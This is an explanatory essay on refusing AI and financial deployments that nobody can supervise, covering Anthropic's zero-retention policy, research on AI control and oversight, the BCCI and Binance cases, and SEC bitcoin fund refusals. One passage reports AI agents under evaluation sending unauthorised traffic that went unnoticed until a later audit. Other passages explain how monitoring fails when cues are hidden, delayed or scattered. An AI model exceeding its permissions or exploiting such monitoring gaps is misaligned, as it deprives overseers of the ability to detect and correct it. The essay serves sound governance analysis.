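# Refusing AI deployments that cannot be supervised

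## What it means to refuse a deployment as unsupervisable

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began offering Claude Fable 5, which it considered a substantial step up from its earlier models. It would not supply the model under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer keeps no copy of what a customer sends or receives. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some misuse can be detected only across many requests, not by safeguards that examine one request at a time. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, customers with the wrong retention setting found the model marked "unavailable".

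Anthropic relied on the principle that an authority or a developer may turn down a deployment because nobody could supervise it, even though nobody has shown that it does harm. Its reason therefore did not depend on any of these customers having misused anything. Deployment means putting an AI system into use, whether by public release, by sale to a customer or inside the developer's own organisation. Supervision is the ability to detect failures of a system in use and to stop, correct or remedy them in time. Monitoring is the part of supervision that detects failures, by collecting and reading information about how the system behaves and how people use it. A deployment is unsupervisable when no available arrangement gives adequate supervision at present, whether or not the deployment is harmful. Regulators of banks, investment funds, medicines and sensitive exports have used related principles,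 and much of the evidence about how this one works in practice comes from them.

Anthropic's refusal was mild. Customers could use Fable 5 if they let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days, and those who would not could keep using older models on their existing terms. This is a conditional approval, which is permission that holds only while stated monitoring or restrictions are in place. It looks like a refusal only to customers who cannot meet the condition.

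### Four findings that can support a refusal

A ground of refusal is the finding on which an authority or developer bases its decision to say no. At least four findings can do the job, and people often run them together:

1. The product is harmful, and the evidence shows it.
2. The applicant has not shown that the product is safe.
3. Nobody could adequately supervise the product in use.
4. The applicant withholds information that a supervisor would need.

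Each ground for refusal calls for a different remedy. A harmful product has to change. An applicant who has not shown that a product is safe needs more evidence, and one who withholds information need only disclose it. An unsupervisable deployment needs monitoring instruments, a narrower use, or someone who can watch and intervene.

Too little testing is a different problem from a lack of supervision. Suppose a company sells a program that sets the chlorine dose in small rural waterworks. Engineers have tested it for five years against thousands of recorded conditions, and it has outperformed human operators throughout. But no one can monitor the program after it is sold, because the waterworks have no staff or network connection, the program keeps no log, and the company sells through wholesalers and does not know who owns a copy. Now suppose an insurer wants to let an AI system draft payments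 to claimants after one week of testing. Two clerks read every payment, each payment waits a day before it leaves the bank, and either clerk can cancel it or switch the system off.

The waterworks program has good evidence of safety but no supervision, while the payment system is well supervised but has hardly any evidence of safety. An authority that refused both as "unsafe" would not tell either applicant what to fix. The waterworks program needs to be made visible to supervisors, which more testing would not do, and the payment system needs a test record, which more clerks would not provide.

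Still, the two defects are connected. Tests cover only the conditions that the testers thought of, so if a new contaminant turns up in the water supply, nobody will learn that the doses are wrong until people fall ill. Close watching makes up for thin testing only where the watchers can undo what goes wrong. The insurer's two clerks can cancel a payment with only a day's delay, but they would be much less useful if the system were opening valves in a chemical plant.

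A finding that the applicant withheld information is different, because it concerns the applicant's conduct. If the waterworks company had a customer list and refused to show it, supervision might be feasible, but the company would be preventing it. In practice, this finding is easily mixed with a finding of unsupervisability. In its *First Supervisory Notice* (2021), the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, judged the crypto firm Binance Markets "not capable of being effectively supervised" after the firm had declined to answer its questions. Developers also mix their grounds for refusal. In a statement about the US Department of War, Anthropic declined to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. It said that current systems are too unreliable and that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today". A more reliable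 model would resolve the first objection, but the guardrails would still be missing.

### Control, oversight and their limits

Whether anyone could supervise a given system is partly a technical matter. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use "control" and "oversight", found the usage muddled, and proposed a distinction. Control consists of technical and managerial measures that people take before or during operation to prevent failures, such as limits written into the software, a sandbox that limits what the system can access, a shutdown procedure, or a person who must approve each action. Oversight detects failures and leads to a remedy, or gives managers a reason to prevent the next one. It mostly examines what a system has already done, though a person may also exercise it live. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision"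 for the two together. Their sense is slightly wider than the one above because it includes some work before launch, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

Oversight can prevent harm only if it is paired with control. For example, an alarm that flags a suspicious transaction prevents nothing unless someone can then block the transaction. Control can sometimes work without live oversight, but only if the designers know the system, get enough feedback from it, and specify in advance every situation in which the limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel-injection system, which works too fast for a person to follow but doesn't need live oversight because engineers can define its limits beforehand and build them in. Speed alone therefore doesn't make a system unsupervisable. They think nobody can yet write limits that will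 reliably hold when the context shifts or the system's scope of action has no fixed boundary, as with a general-purpose AI agent, though they note research that might change this.

Speed is only one obstacle to live oversight. When a language model proposes a change to a large, complicated program, a reviewer may have plenty of time to examine it and still not know what it will do. Manheim and Homewood point out that even the programmers actively developing a system often miss the effects of code changes. Tests or a formal proof can check such a change, but a person watching the edits as they are made adds little. Manheim and Homewood are equally sceptical of placing a human in the loop merely to approve what the software has already decided, since such a system may leave no room for the human's own judgment.

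Live oversight requires a person who understands the system and its outputs and has time to step in before harm occurs. Oversight after the event requires that somebody can reverse the failure, or at least contain the damage at a tolerable cost. Banks handle some fraud this way, missing the transaction as it happens but spotting it later and recovering the money. Every kind of oversight requires detection, and extra staff cannot make up for a lack of understanding. A colleague may catch an error that a reviewer misses through tiredness, but both will miss it if neither understands that type of error.

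Detection can fail even when all the evidence exists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a watcher weighs cues to judge how likely and how serious a problem is. It notes that the task gets harder when the cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Anthropic was worried about scattered cues under zero data retention. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of delay at OpenAI. In May 2026, engineers with full access to the systems noticed that AI agents under evaluation were sending some unauthorised traffic, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

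Some systems need no supervision. Manheim and Homewood suggest that AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, is arguably one, because its underlying models have their own protections against dangerous material and using them in a game adds little risk. They warn, however, that developers can easily call entertainment harmless without thinking about what the tool can do. They argue only from definitions and examples, so they do not estimate how many real deployments meet the conditions. They also leave the decision about which deployments to refuse to wider risk management and public debate. Concluding that a deployment should not go ahead because it cannot be supervised requires a separate argument.

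### Cannot be supervised by whom, and until when

The same product can be supervisable in one deployment and not in another. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that reacts to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This works while a passenger is there to notice, but if the same car makes deliveries with nobody aboard, it is no longer supervised. Anyone who finds that something "cannot be supervised" therefore has to specify by whom and for how long.

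The broadest claim is that no person or body, however well placed, could detect the system's failures and act in time. Such claims usually assume the system runs at its full speed and scope. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) observes that highly autonomous systems often work faster than people can react, which rules out real-time monitoring, and that slowing them down or narrowing what they may decide could make human supervision possible again. These limits would reduce some of the performance that made the systems attractive. An applicant who will not accept that loss has made a commercial choice, which an authority should not mistake for a technical impossibility.

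A narrower claim is that this particular authority cannot supervise the deployment, though somebody else might. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem along the chain of companies that produce an AI service, none of which sees the whole. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it. The firm that uses the model knows its own purposes, but it may never learn of the limitations, sometimes because a supplier keeps them confidential. A financial regulator with powers only over banks may therefore need information held by a software company it cannot question.

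Legal reach is also not enough for supervision. Reed and colleagues hold that oversight is meaningful only where reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish technical control, which means someone can monitor or stop the system, from institutional control, which means an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A system with a working off-switch is therefore still unsupervised if nobody has the authority to use it.

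A refusal can also mean "not yet", as it came to mean in the zero-retention dispute. Customers could always read their own traffic, but Anthropic could not unless it kept copies. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI previewed in August 2026. Automated systems search for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer holds, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies. Anthropic then announced a comparable scheme, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which activity data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, automated detection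 runs over a rolling window of that data, and flags go to the customer's staff.

So the deployment had been unsupervisable only under the arrangements available at the time. Neither announcement gives figures for the misuse caught under the new arrangements, so their effectiveness is harder to judge. Before its scheme was ready, Anthropic also let eligible customers use the models without retention for their own internal business applications. It kept its real-time classifiers running on that traffic, but the concession suggests that it considered monitoring across requests valuable for these customers, though not indispensable.

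### Three versions of the principle, and who carries the burden of proof

The principle has three versions. The strict version requires refusing every unsupervisable deployment, whatever the stakes. The conditional version requires refusal only where severe harm is credible and the risk would be acceptable only with supervision. The presumptive version requires refusal unless the applicant shows on other grounds that the deployment is safe enough.

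AI Dungeon is a problem for the strict version, which is supposed to ignore the stakes. If someone sold the game as an offline program that nobody could monitor, a strict authority would have to ban it. A defender might reply that a harmless game needs no supervision, so having none is "adequate" and the game was never unsupervisable. But this reply uses the stakes to decide what counts as adequate, which turns the strict version into the conditional one.

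The other two versions differ in who bears the burden of proof, and so in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. On the most natural reading, the conditional version places the burden on the authority, which must make a credible case that the harm could be severe and that supervision is what would prevent it. Making a credible case takes less than showing that both claims are true, and most of the disagreement will be about how much less. Under the presumptive version, the authority only has to find that nobody could supervise the deployment, and the burden then passes to the applicant.

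Suppose two competent laboratories disagree about the waterworks program's test results. Severe harm is credible because bad water can poison a town. A conditional authority must still argue that testing has not reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it may fail because the laboratories disagree. A presumptive authority refuses the program because the seller has not settled the doubt. If the laboratories agreed that the program was excellent, a presumptive authority could approve it, but a strict authority still could not. The insurer's payment system passes under all three versions, so anyone who wants to stop it has to say plainly that its safety is unproven.

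An applicant trying to overcome the presumption would typically offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Manheim and Homewood want developers to make the same kind of argument about supervision, and they provide a documentation template and a five-level maturity scale to help. In their view, saying that there is a human in the loop does not show that the supervision is sufficient for the risk.

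AI law scholars have already proposed moving the burden. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) observed that policymakers tend to presume a firm's AI is legal and investigate only on suspicion. They proposed "unlawfulness by default", under which some developers would have to demonstrate before deployment that their systems met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They returned to the subject in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). Their scheme is close to the presumptive version but wider, because it puts the burden on those developers from the start, whether or not anyone could supervise their products, and correctability, the requirement nearest to supervision, is one of five.

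Reed and colleagues give a reason to shift the burden, though their point is about liability. A firm that monitors its AI thoroughly creates evidence against itself and a duty to intervene, while a firm that barely looks can plead ignorance. Under a rule that refuses unsupervisable deployments, a firm that builds no monitoring may be denied permission to deploy, so ignorance is no longer an advantage. The conditional version has this effect only where the stakes are high, which may be enough.

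### A regulator's refusal and a developer's

A regulator that refuses a deployment closes a market, at least within its territory, and the law requires it to justify the refusal. The FCA's notice to Binance, for instance, cited a statutory power, gave reasons and allowed 28 days for a referral to a tribunal. In the United States, the Constitution may require something similar. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on *Bell v. Burson*, a case about a Georgia motor-vehicle law, to argue that a government that wants to revoke an AI company's licence may have to give the company a hearing first, although courts would probably let it act immediately in an emergency. That reasoning covers licences already in force, and a company applying for its first might be owed less.

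Developers are under no such constraints. Anthropic made data retention a condition of supply, loosened it when customers in regulated industries said they could not accept it, and reserved the right to withdraw the exception. A bank that objected could not appeal to a tribunal, but it could switch to OpenAI, which advertised that it would keep offering zero retention. This makes a developer's refusal less burdensome for the customer but also less protective, because someone intending misuse can also switch providers.

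The contrast is sharpest when a developer wants to use a new system inside its own organisation, because it is then both the applicant and the authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outside evaluators of the leading AI laboratories can look and warn but cannot stop anything, so if a developer refuses itself permission and later changes its mind, nobody outside can hold it to the refusal.

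## Banks and crypto firms that could not be supervised

Since the 1990s, the law in Europe and the United States has required bank supervisors to turn away certain banks that nobody can supervise. Much of this law responds to the fraud at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which collapsed in 1991. Thirty years later, Britain's conduct regulator used a similar rule against the crypto firm Binance Markets.

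### How BCCI avoided having a supervisor

Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972 with capital from Middle Eastern investors and Bank of America. When it closed, it had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries, according to the Bank for International Settlements study *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992). A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks. BCCI S.A., chartered in Luxembourg, ran 47 branches, and BCCI Overseas, chartered in the Cayman Islands, ran 63. Other subsidiaries and affiliates ran another 255 offices.

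No authority was responsible for supervising the whole BCCI group. Luxembourg did not supervise holding companies, and BCCI did little business there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed, according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 US Senate report on BCCI by John Kerry and Hank Brown. BCCI managed most of its business from London, but the Bank of England, then Britain's banking supervisor, regarded it as a foreign bank and left its supervision to Luxembourg and the Caymans. BCCI also divided its audit between two firms, one for Luxembourg and one for the Caymans.

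The group therefore escaped consolidated supervision, in which one authority examines a bank's worldwide business as a whole. Without such supervision, a bank can move a loss out of whichever company the examiners are visiting. John Heimann, a former US bank regulator, told the senators that some American owners used to shift assets between state-chartered and nationally chartered banks to improve their examination results, until the agencies started coordinating their visits. Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor (1991) testified in *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI* that BCCI had apparently created one affiliate solely to hold fraudulent transactions that it could not safely carry out itself. Kerry and Brown concluded in their report, *The BCCI Affair*, that Abedi had designed the structure to evade government control.

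Heimann had dealt with BCCI in the mid-1970s, when he was New York State's chief banking regulator. A young man with little money applied to take over a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann discovered that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts, so no one could determine its financial position. He stopped the application for that reason, not because he had found fraud.

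The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made the opposite decision in 1981 and let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a bank holding company later called First American. BCCI was advising the investors, and officials worried that it was the real buyer. They collected financial statements, ran background checks and held a hearing, at which the investors denied that BCCI was involved in the purchase. Corrigan and colleagues, all Federal Reserve officials, argued that they had no grounds to refuse because the law did not let them act on suspicion. Kerry and Brown replied that the Federal Reserve had substantial circumstantial evidence and chose to rely on the investors' assurances.

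The assurances were false, and BCCI secretly controlled First American for years. BCCI's role had been plain in the New York case but was hidden in Washington. The burden of proof also differed. Heimann treated the obscurity of BCCI's finances as a reason to refuse, while at the Federal Reserve the same obscurity helped the applicants.

### The closure and the Bingham inquiry

Britain could have refused BCCI in 1979, when a new Banking Act introduced licences for deposit-takers. The Bank of England denied BCCI the status of a full bank but licensed it to take deposits. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, later told Parliament that BCCI was profitable at the time, its auditors had raised no formal reservations and Luxembourg's regulator was not complaining (Hansard, 1992). In the early 1980s the Bank tried to move BCCI into a structure that it could supervise, but Abedi refused and the Bank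 did not insist.

In the spring of 1990, the auditors Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England about large loan losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank backed a rescue in which Abu Dhabi's government and ruling family raised their stake from about 30 to 77 percent, and it let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi. Later it tentatively agreed that BCCI could reorganise as three separate banks, based in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. Kerry and Brown thought this agreement showed extraordinarily poor judgement, because a divided structure had prevented regulators from supervising BCCI in the first place.

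The Bank dropped the plan in late June 1991, after a draft report from Price Waterhouse alleged widespread fraud and falsified accounts. On 5 July several authorities acted together:

- Luxembourg's regulator asked a court to suspend BCCI S.A.'s payments and put it under controlled management.
- The Bank of England petitioned a London court to wind up BCCI S.A. and appoint provisional liquidators.
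- The Governor of the Cayman Islands appointed a receiver to take over BCCI Overseas.
- State officials in New York and California seized BCCI's agencies there.

Luxembourg then asked the other countries with BCCI S.A. branches to do the same. According to BIS, the accountants running BCCI S.A. estimated that creditors would recover less than ten cents on the dollar, or 30 to 40 cents if Abu Dhabi contributed. Kerry and Brown credited BCCI's exposure mainly to a criminal investigation by Manhattan's district attorney, and gave little credit to any bank supervisor.

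The British government had meanwhile asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate how the authorities had supervised BCCI. According to a government statement in the House of Lords, also in Hansard (1992), he concluded that the Bank of England had been slow to impose a suitable supervisory regime, had relied on Luxembourg for too long, and should have pursued its leads more vigorously. His most important lesson was that the law should forbid group structures that prevent supervisors from seeing clearly how the business is run. He thought closer supervision of every bank would be the wrong response to BCCI.

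Bingham also wrote that if the Bank could not find out how a group did its business, it was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence". When an opposition MP, Calum Macdonald, put this passage to Nelson in the Commons, Nelson answered that Bingham had found no concrete evidence of malpractice as of 1979. That does not answer Bingham, who thought the Bank had to refuse because it could not tell whether BCCI was prudent. An opaque structure would also keep the Bank from finding evidence of malpractice.

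It is less certain that a refusal would have prevented the losses. Bingham thought that insisting firmly on a new structure might have prevented part of the fraud or exposed it much earlier, but said one could only speculate about how different events would have been. The American experience somewhat supports early refusal. The Federal Reserve never allowed BCCI to take deposits from the US public, and when BCCI closed, its last two US agencies owed outsiders less than $25 million, while its 25 British branches held deposits of £1.85 billion.

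Still, BCCI got into the US by buying banks through nominees, people who held the shares on its behalf. Regulators could not turn it away because they could not identify it as the buyer. The failure of one of those banks, Independence Bank in California, cost the bank insurance fund an estimated $130 million or more.

Nelson's argument about timing was stronger. Closing a bank that already has depositors hurts them, so before revoking a licence the Bank of England also had to consider whether doing so would serve their interests. It often stopped short of revocation. In about six years, according to Hansard, it revoked 17 authorisations, restricted 28, persuaded 18 institutions to give theirs up, and on 35 occasions got banks to fix their problems without loss to depositors. Refusing an applicant harms no existing customers if it hasn't opened yet, which is a reason to decide whether a firm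 can be supervised before letting it open.

### The rules that followed

Banking supervisors had described BCCI's type of arrangement eight years before the collapse. They agree international standards through the Basle Committee (now spelled Basel), whose *Authorisation Procedures for Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) discussed banks that incorporate in one country and do most of their business elsewhere. If nobody supervised such a bank at home, a host country that it wanted to enter should discourage it and "if legally possible, prevent" its entry. If home supervision existed but was inadequate, the host could refuse a licence or impose conditions.

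In July 1992 the Basle Committee replaced this advice with its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups*, which its members expected each other to meet. Under these standards, a host country should check that the home authority has agreed to the bank's expansion, that each country may collect information from its own banks' offices in the other, and that the home authority has the "practical capability" to supervise the whole group. A capable authority receives and verifies financial information on the group's worldwide business, and can stop the group from adopting structures that hinder supervision or from opening offices in particular countries.

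If these conditions are not met and the home authority cannot or will not begin to fix the problem, the host should keep the bank out. The host can still admit the bank if the home authority is actively working to acquire the missing abilities. Alternatively, the host may admit the bank under whatever restrictions it thinks necessary, provided that it supervises the local business itself.

Both exceptions concern supervision, and a bank does not qualify for either merely by being sound. The host considers the bank's capital and risk management, but good results there do not excuse the absence of a capable home supervisor. This is harsher than the presumptive version of the principle, which would let the bank prove its safety by other means. It comes close to the strict version, though only within an industry where everyone already accepts that failures can be severe. A prudent bank may therefore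 lose a market because its own government supervises badly, which the bank can do little about.

Under the European rule adopted after BCCI, national authorities could authorise a bank with "close links" to other companies only if those links did not prevent effective supervision. A bank has close links with its parent, its subsidiaries, its parent's other subsidiaries, and any company that holds at least 20 percent of it or in which it holds at least 20 percent. Authorities also had to refuse authorisation if effective supervision was prevented by the laws of a country outside the European Community, or by difficulties in enforcing them, for example because the bank's parent was based there. Under Britain's version, the Bank of England had to refuse a new applicant in this position but could choose whether to revoke an existing bank's authorisation.

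The United States had already passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in December 1991. Under *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve may not approve a foreign bank's branch or agency unless it finds that the home authorities supervise the bank comprehensively and on a consolidated basis. The bank must also have supplied the information needed to assess its application. The Code now has an exception for banks whose home authorities are actively working towards consolidated supervision, but none that would let the Federal Reserve make up for missing home supervision by supervising the local office itself.

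The Federal Reserve can also deny an application if it does not receive the information it requested in time. For foreign banks' offices, this reverses the position in the First American case, where, according to Corrigan and colleagues, a lack of evidence favoured the applicant. Closing an existing office for poor home supervision is harder, because the Federal Reserve must find both that consolidated supervision is missing and that the home authorities are making no demonstrable progress towards it. It must also normally offer the bank a hearing.

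Kerry and Brown wrote that the new Act barred banks with no central regulator but not banks whose only regulator was in a haven with lax rules. They thought BCCI's deceptions would have been just as hard to penetrate if it had been based entirely in the Caymans. The statute requires "comprehensive" supervision and the Basle Committee requires "practical capability," and either standard allows an authority to refuse such a bank. But the authority then has to judge how well a foreign regulator works, which is much harder than checking that one exists.

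### The notice to Binance Markets

Britain now applies a similar test to financial firms generally. To be authorised and stay authorised, a firm must meet a set of threshold conditions, one of which is that the FCA can supervise it effectively. Relevant circumstances include the complexity of the firm's activities and products, how it organises its business, and whether its membership of a group is likely to prevent supervision. The condition also covers close links with other parties and foreign laws that obstruct supervision.

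In May 2020 the Binance group, which ran the world's largest crypto exchange, acquired Binance Markets, a small British company authorised in 2018 under another name. The FCA banned the sale of crypto derivatives to ordinary British consumers in October 2020. It later learned that the group's website, binance.com, seemed to be offering them, and nothing appeared to stop customers in Britain from buying them.

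The FCA sent Binance Markets two formal requests for information, one in April 2021 under money-laundering rules and one in May under its general powers. Both asked for the name and function of every company in the group, and which of them British customers dealt with when they used binance.com. Binance Markets replied to the April request that the questions about the wider group were not "appropriate, or in any way relevant" to its own application to register as a crypto business. Its reply to the May request still did not identify the company behind the website, and it was unsure which products the site offered to which customers. It did answer some questions. For instance, it supplied more information about its "stock tokens" the second time, after an inadequate first answer.

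On 25 June 2021 the FCA prohibited Binance Markets from carrying out any regulated activity without written consent. The firm had to announce this on the group's website and apps, withdraw its advertising by the end of the month, and preserve all records about British consumers in the United Kingdom. Given the firm's earlier answers, the FCA thought it was unlikely to receive enough information to tell whether the firm was following the rules. It said the group's complex structure and geographical spread seemed to make the problem worse.

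The FCA also had a separate and much simpler ground, because it may restrict a firm that has not used its permission for twelve months, and Binance Markets had confirmed that it had done no regulated business since the takeover. Each ground was a lawful basis for acting, but the notice therefore doesn't show that the FCA would have acted on the supervision finding alone.

The condition also had little practical effect. It stopped a company that had not started trading, while the exchange that had worried the FCA stayed open. The FCA could deny the group a regulated business in Britain, but it could not use the condition to close a foreign website. Activities outside British regulation needed no authorisation, and in the statement that the FCA made it publish, the firm told users of binance.com that their arrangements would not change.

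In November 2023 Binance Holdings, the group's main company, pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violating sanctions law. It agreed to pay more than $4 billion. These were failings of the wider group, which supports the FCA's view that it needed to look beyond the British subsidiary. But the guilty plea doesn't show that answers to the FCA's questions would have revealed them. One case also can't show how often regulators are right to distrust a firm that won't answer. Estimating that would require following the firms that regulators turned away and finding out how many were sound.

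### Structure, conduct or product

The refusals in this section have different grounds. Bingham's duty to refuse and the close-links rule concern the structure of the applicant's group. The Basle standards mainly concern the ability of another country's authority to supervise. In Binance's case, the FCA relied chiefly on the firm's conduct and treated its poor answers as evidence that supervision would fail. None of the refusals was based on a finding that a product was too opaque for anyone to supervise.

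The easiest kind of refusal to apply to an AI developer is one based on its conduct. A regulator can ask which company operates a model, who can shut it down and what records exist, and it can refuse permission if the developer won't say. But this does not give the regulator grounds to refuse a developer that answers every question about a system nobody can monitor.

The comparison between BCCI and AI services is less close on corporate structure. BCCI's companies belonged to one group under common management, so a regulator could demand a reorganisation as a condition of a licence. Reed and colleagues found that many AI services have a chain of companies behind them, which no single owner could reorganise. A regulator would probably have to require those companies to share information with one another, or make one of them answerable for the finished service.

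The Basle approach also assumes that there is a home authority for the host country to assess. Proposals for standing supervision of AI companies would create such authorities, but a country that applied the rule before other countries had them would have to refuse most foreign developers or supervise the local business itself. A host country can require a foreign bank to have separate local management and capital, but an AI developer's local business may be little more than a sales office, while the model runs in another country and serves customers everywhere. The host could still demand local logs and the power to cut off local service, but it would have little control over training or updates.

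Banking offers the least guidance about the product itself. The reforms after BCCI rest on the assumption that supervisors who can see a group's complete accounts can understand them. An AI developer could hand over its model, training records and logs, and reviewers might still be unable to predict what the system will do. The US refusals of bitcoin funds are somewhat closer to the AI case, because regulators based them on the market underlying the product. In British financial law, the nearest basis for refusing such a developer would be the part of the threshold condition that covers complex activities and products. The FCA did not need to rely on that part against Binance Markets.

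## The bitcoin funds refused for lack of market surveillance

Until January 2024, no American stock exchange could list a fund that held bitcoin directly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had rejected every application since the investors Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss first proposed such a fund in 2013, according to Baker McKenzie's *DC Circuit Hands Victory to Grayscale and Future of Spot Bitcoin ETFs* (2023). The SEC objected that the exchanges had not shown they could detect and deter manipulation affecting the funds. It said it was not judging whether bitcoin was a good investment. Unlike the bank refusals, this objection did not concern an applicant's honesty or corporate structure.

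### What the exchanges wanted to list

A spot bitcoin fund buys bitcoin and sells shares in its holdings. "Spot" means that the bitcoin changes hands immediately. A bitcoin futures fund holds futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a set price on a later date. The futures in this dispute trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which another federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, supervises. Spot bitcoin trades around the clock on platforms across the world, and no US agency supervised those platforms comprehensively.

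Listing helps keep a fund's share price close to the value of its assets. When the shares get too expensive, large trading firms can give the fund new assets in exchange for new shares and sell those shares at a profit, which pushes the price back down. When the shares get too cheap, the firms can do the reverse. The Grayscale Bitcoin Trust held about $30 billion of bitcoin in April 2022 but could not use this mechanism, because its shares traded only outside the national exchanges.

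To list a new product, an exchange generally has to change its own rules, which requires the SEC's consent. The Securities Exchange Act requires those rules to be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation and to protect investors. The SEC must approve a rule change if it finds that the change meets the Act's requirements, and must reject it otherwise. The exchange bears the burden of proof. The formal applicant for Grayscale's fund was therefore NYSE Arca, an affiliate of the New York Stock Exchange.

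### The significant-market test

The SEC set out its test in a series of refusals, including the *Order Disapproving a Proposed Rule Change* (2021), which rejected the Valkyrie Bitcoin Fund. An exchange could pass by showing that it had a comprehensive surveillance-sharing agreement with a regulated market of significant size related to bitcoin. Without one, it had to show that there was enough other protection against fraud and manipulation, for example because the bitcoin market was unusually hard to manipulate.

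A surveillance-sharing agreement lets a market investigating suspicious trading obtain another market's records. The SEC expected the agreement to cover trades, clearing (the process of settling them) and customers' identities. Each market had to be reasonably able to obtain and hand over the information, with no law or practice preventing it. Two markets also met the requirement if both belonged to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, whose members share such information.

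"Significant size" was only partly about size. A market qualified if it met two conditions:

- Anyone trying to manipulate the fund would probably have to trade on that market as well.
- Trading in the fund was unlikely to be the main influence on that market's prices.

If a trader drives up the price of bitcoin by buying it on an overseas platform and never uses the CME, the CME's customer records will not identify the trader, however large the CME is. The condition about prices addresses a different problem. Judge Rao explained in *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023) that if trading in the fund dominated the watched market, that market might not reveal a gap between the fund's price and the value of its assets.

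The SEC had precedents for its demand. Every commodity fund it had approved, whether for gold, silver, platinum, palladium or copper, could rely on a regulated futures market. Surveillance-sharing agreements also covered options on American stocks, which trade on exchanges the SEC itself oversees.

This made it very hard to pass by other means. Ordinary markets had these agreements as well as their normal safeguards, so the SEC required a resistance to manipulation that was "novel" and went beyond those safeguards. No exchange had shown such resistance by December 2021. The SEC insisted that it was not asking for a market that nobody could manipulate.

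### How Grayscale's application failed

NYSE Arca applied to list the Grayscale trust in October 2021. The SEC refused in June 2022 and gave its reasons in another *Order Disapproving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022).

The SEC first considered NYSE Arca's claim that other safeguards were sufficient. The exchange conceded that bitcoin was not inherently resistant to manipulation, but said the trust valued its holdings with an index that reduced the danger. The index combined prices from four platforms and gave less weight to any platform whose prices strayed from the rest. The SEC replied that this would weaken the effect of manipulation but not remove it, and that manipulation on other platforms could spread to these four. Investors would also buy and sell the shares at market prices, not at the index price.

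Some supporters argued that the bitcoin market was too large and efficient to manipulate easily. Coinbase, which ran one of the four platforms, reported average trading of about $45 billion a day in 2021. It also found that prices on the platforms at the end of each hour were within 0.2 percent of one another 97 percent of the time. The SEC objected that these figures did not show what happened within the hour. It added that surveillance-sharing agreements were still necessary in the American stock market, where trading takes microseconds. Even the trust's own registration statement warned investors of 2019 reports that 80 to 95 percent of trading volume on bitcoin platforms was false or non-economic.

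NYSE Arca therefore needed a surveillance-sharing agreement. It effectively had one with the CME, because both belonged to the Intermarket Surveillance Group. The SEC accepted that the CME was regulated, but still had to decide whether the CME's bitcoin futures market was of significant size.

NYSE Arca cited trading volumes to show that a manipulator would have to trade on the CME. Between November 2019 and August 2021, $432 billion of bitcoin futures traded on the CME, compared with $624 billion of bitcoin on the index's platforms. The SEC said volumes could not settle the matter and that it needed to know which market's prices moved first. If futures prices follow spot prices, a manipulator can move both by trading only in the spot market. Grayscale's own analysis had found no significant lead in either direction, and other studies gave mixed results, so NYSE Arca had not proved its point.

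NYSE Arca also had to show that the fund would not dominate futures prices. It pointed out that only $6.6 billion had flowed into the trust while the total value of bitcoin grew by $721 billion. The SEC answered that this comparison used the wrong market. The trust's $30 billion of bitcoin far exceeded the roughly $1.7 billion of open bitcoin futures contracts on the CME, and trading in its shares had already reached 23 percent of the CME's volume. NYSE Arca had not explained why such a fund would be unlikely to drive the CME's prices.

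The SEC said that its decisions on bitcoin funds depended on whether the exchange had the means to detect and deter fraud, not on the overall risk of fraud. It refused the fund without finding that anyone had manipulated the trust or that the fund would dominate the futures market. The refusal was for lack of supervision, but it also depended largely on the burden of proof, because the SEC found the evidence on the main points in dispute insufficient rather than unfavourable.

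### Grayscale's challenge

Shortly before refusing Grayscale, the SEC had approved two bitcoin futures funds, Teucrium's in April 2022 and Valkyrie's in May. Their exchanges relied on the same kind of surveillance agreement with the CME. The SEC did not require the exchanges to show that a manipulator would have to trade on the CME. It reasoned that because these funds held CME contracts, the CME would see the effects of manipulation on those contracts even if the manipulator traded elsewhere.

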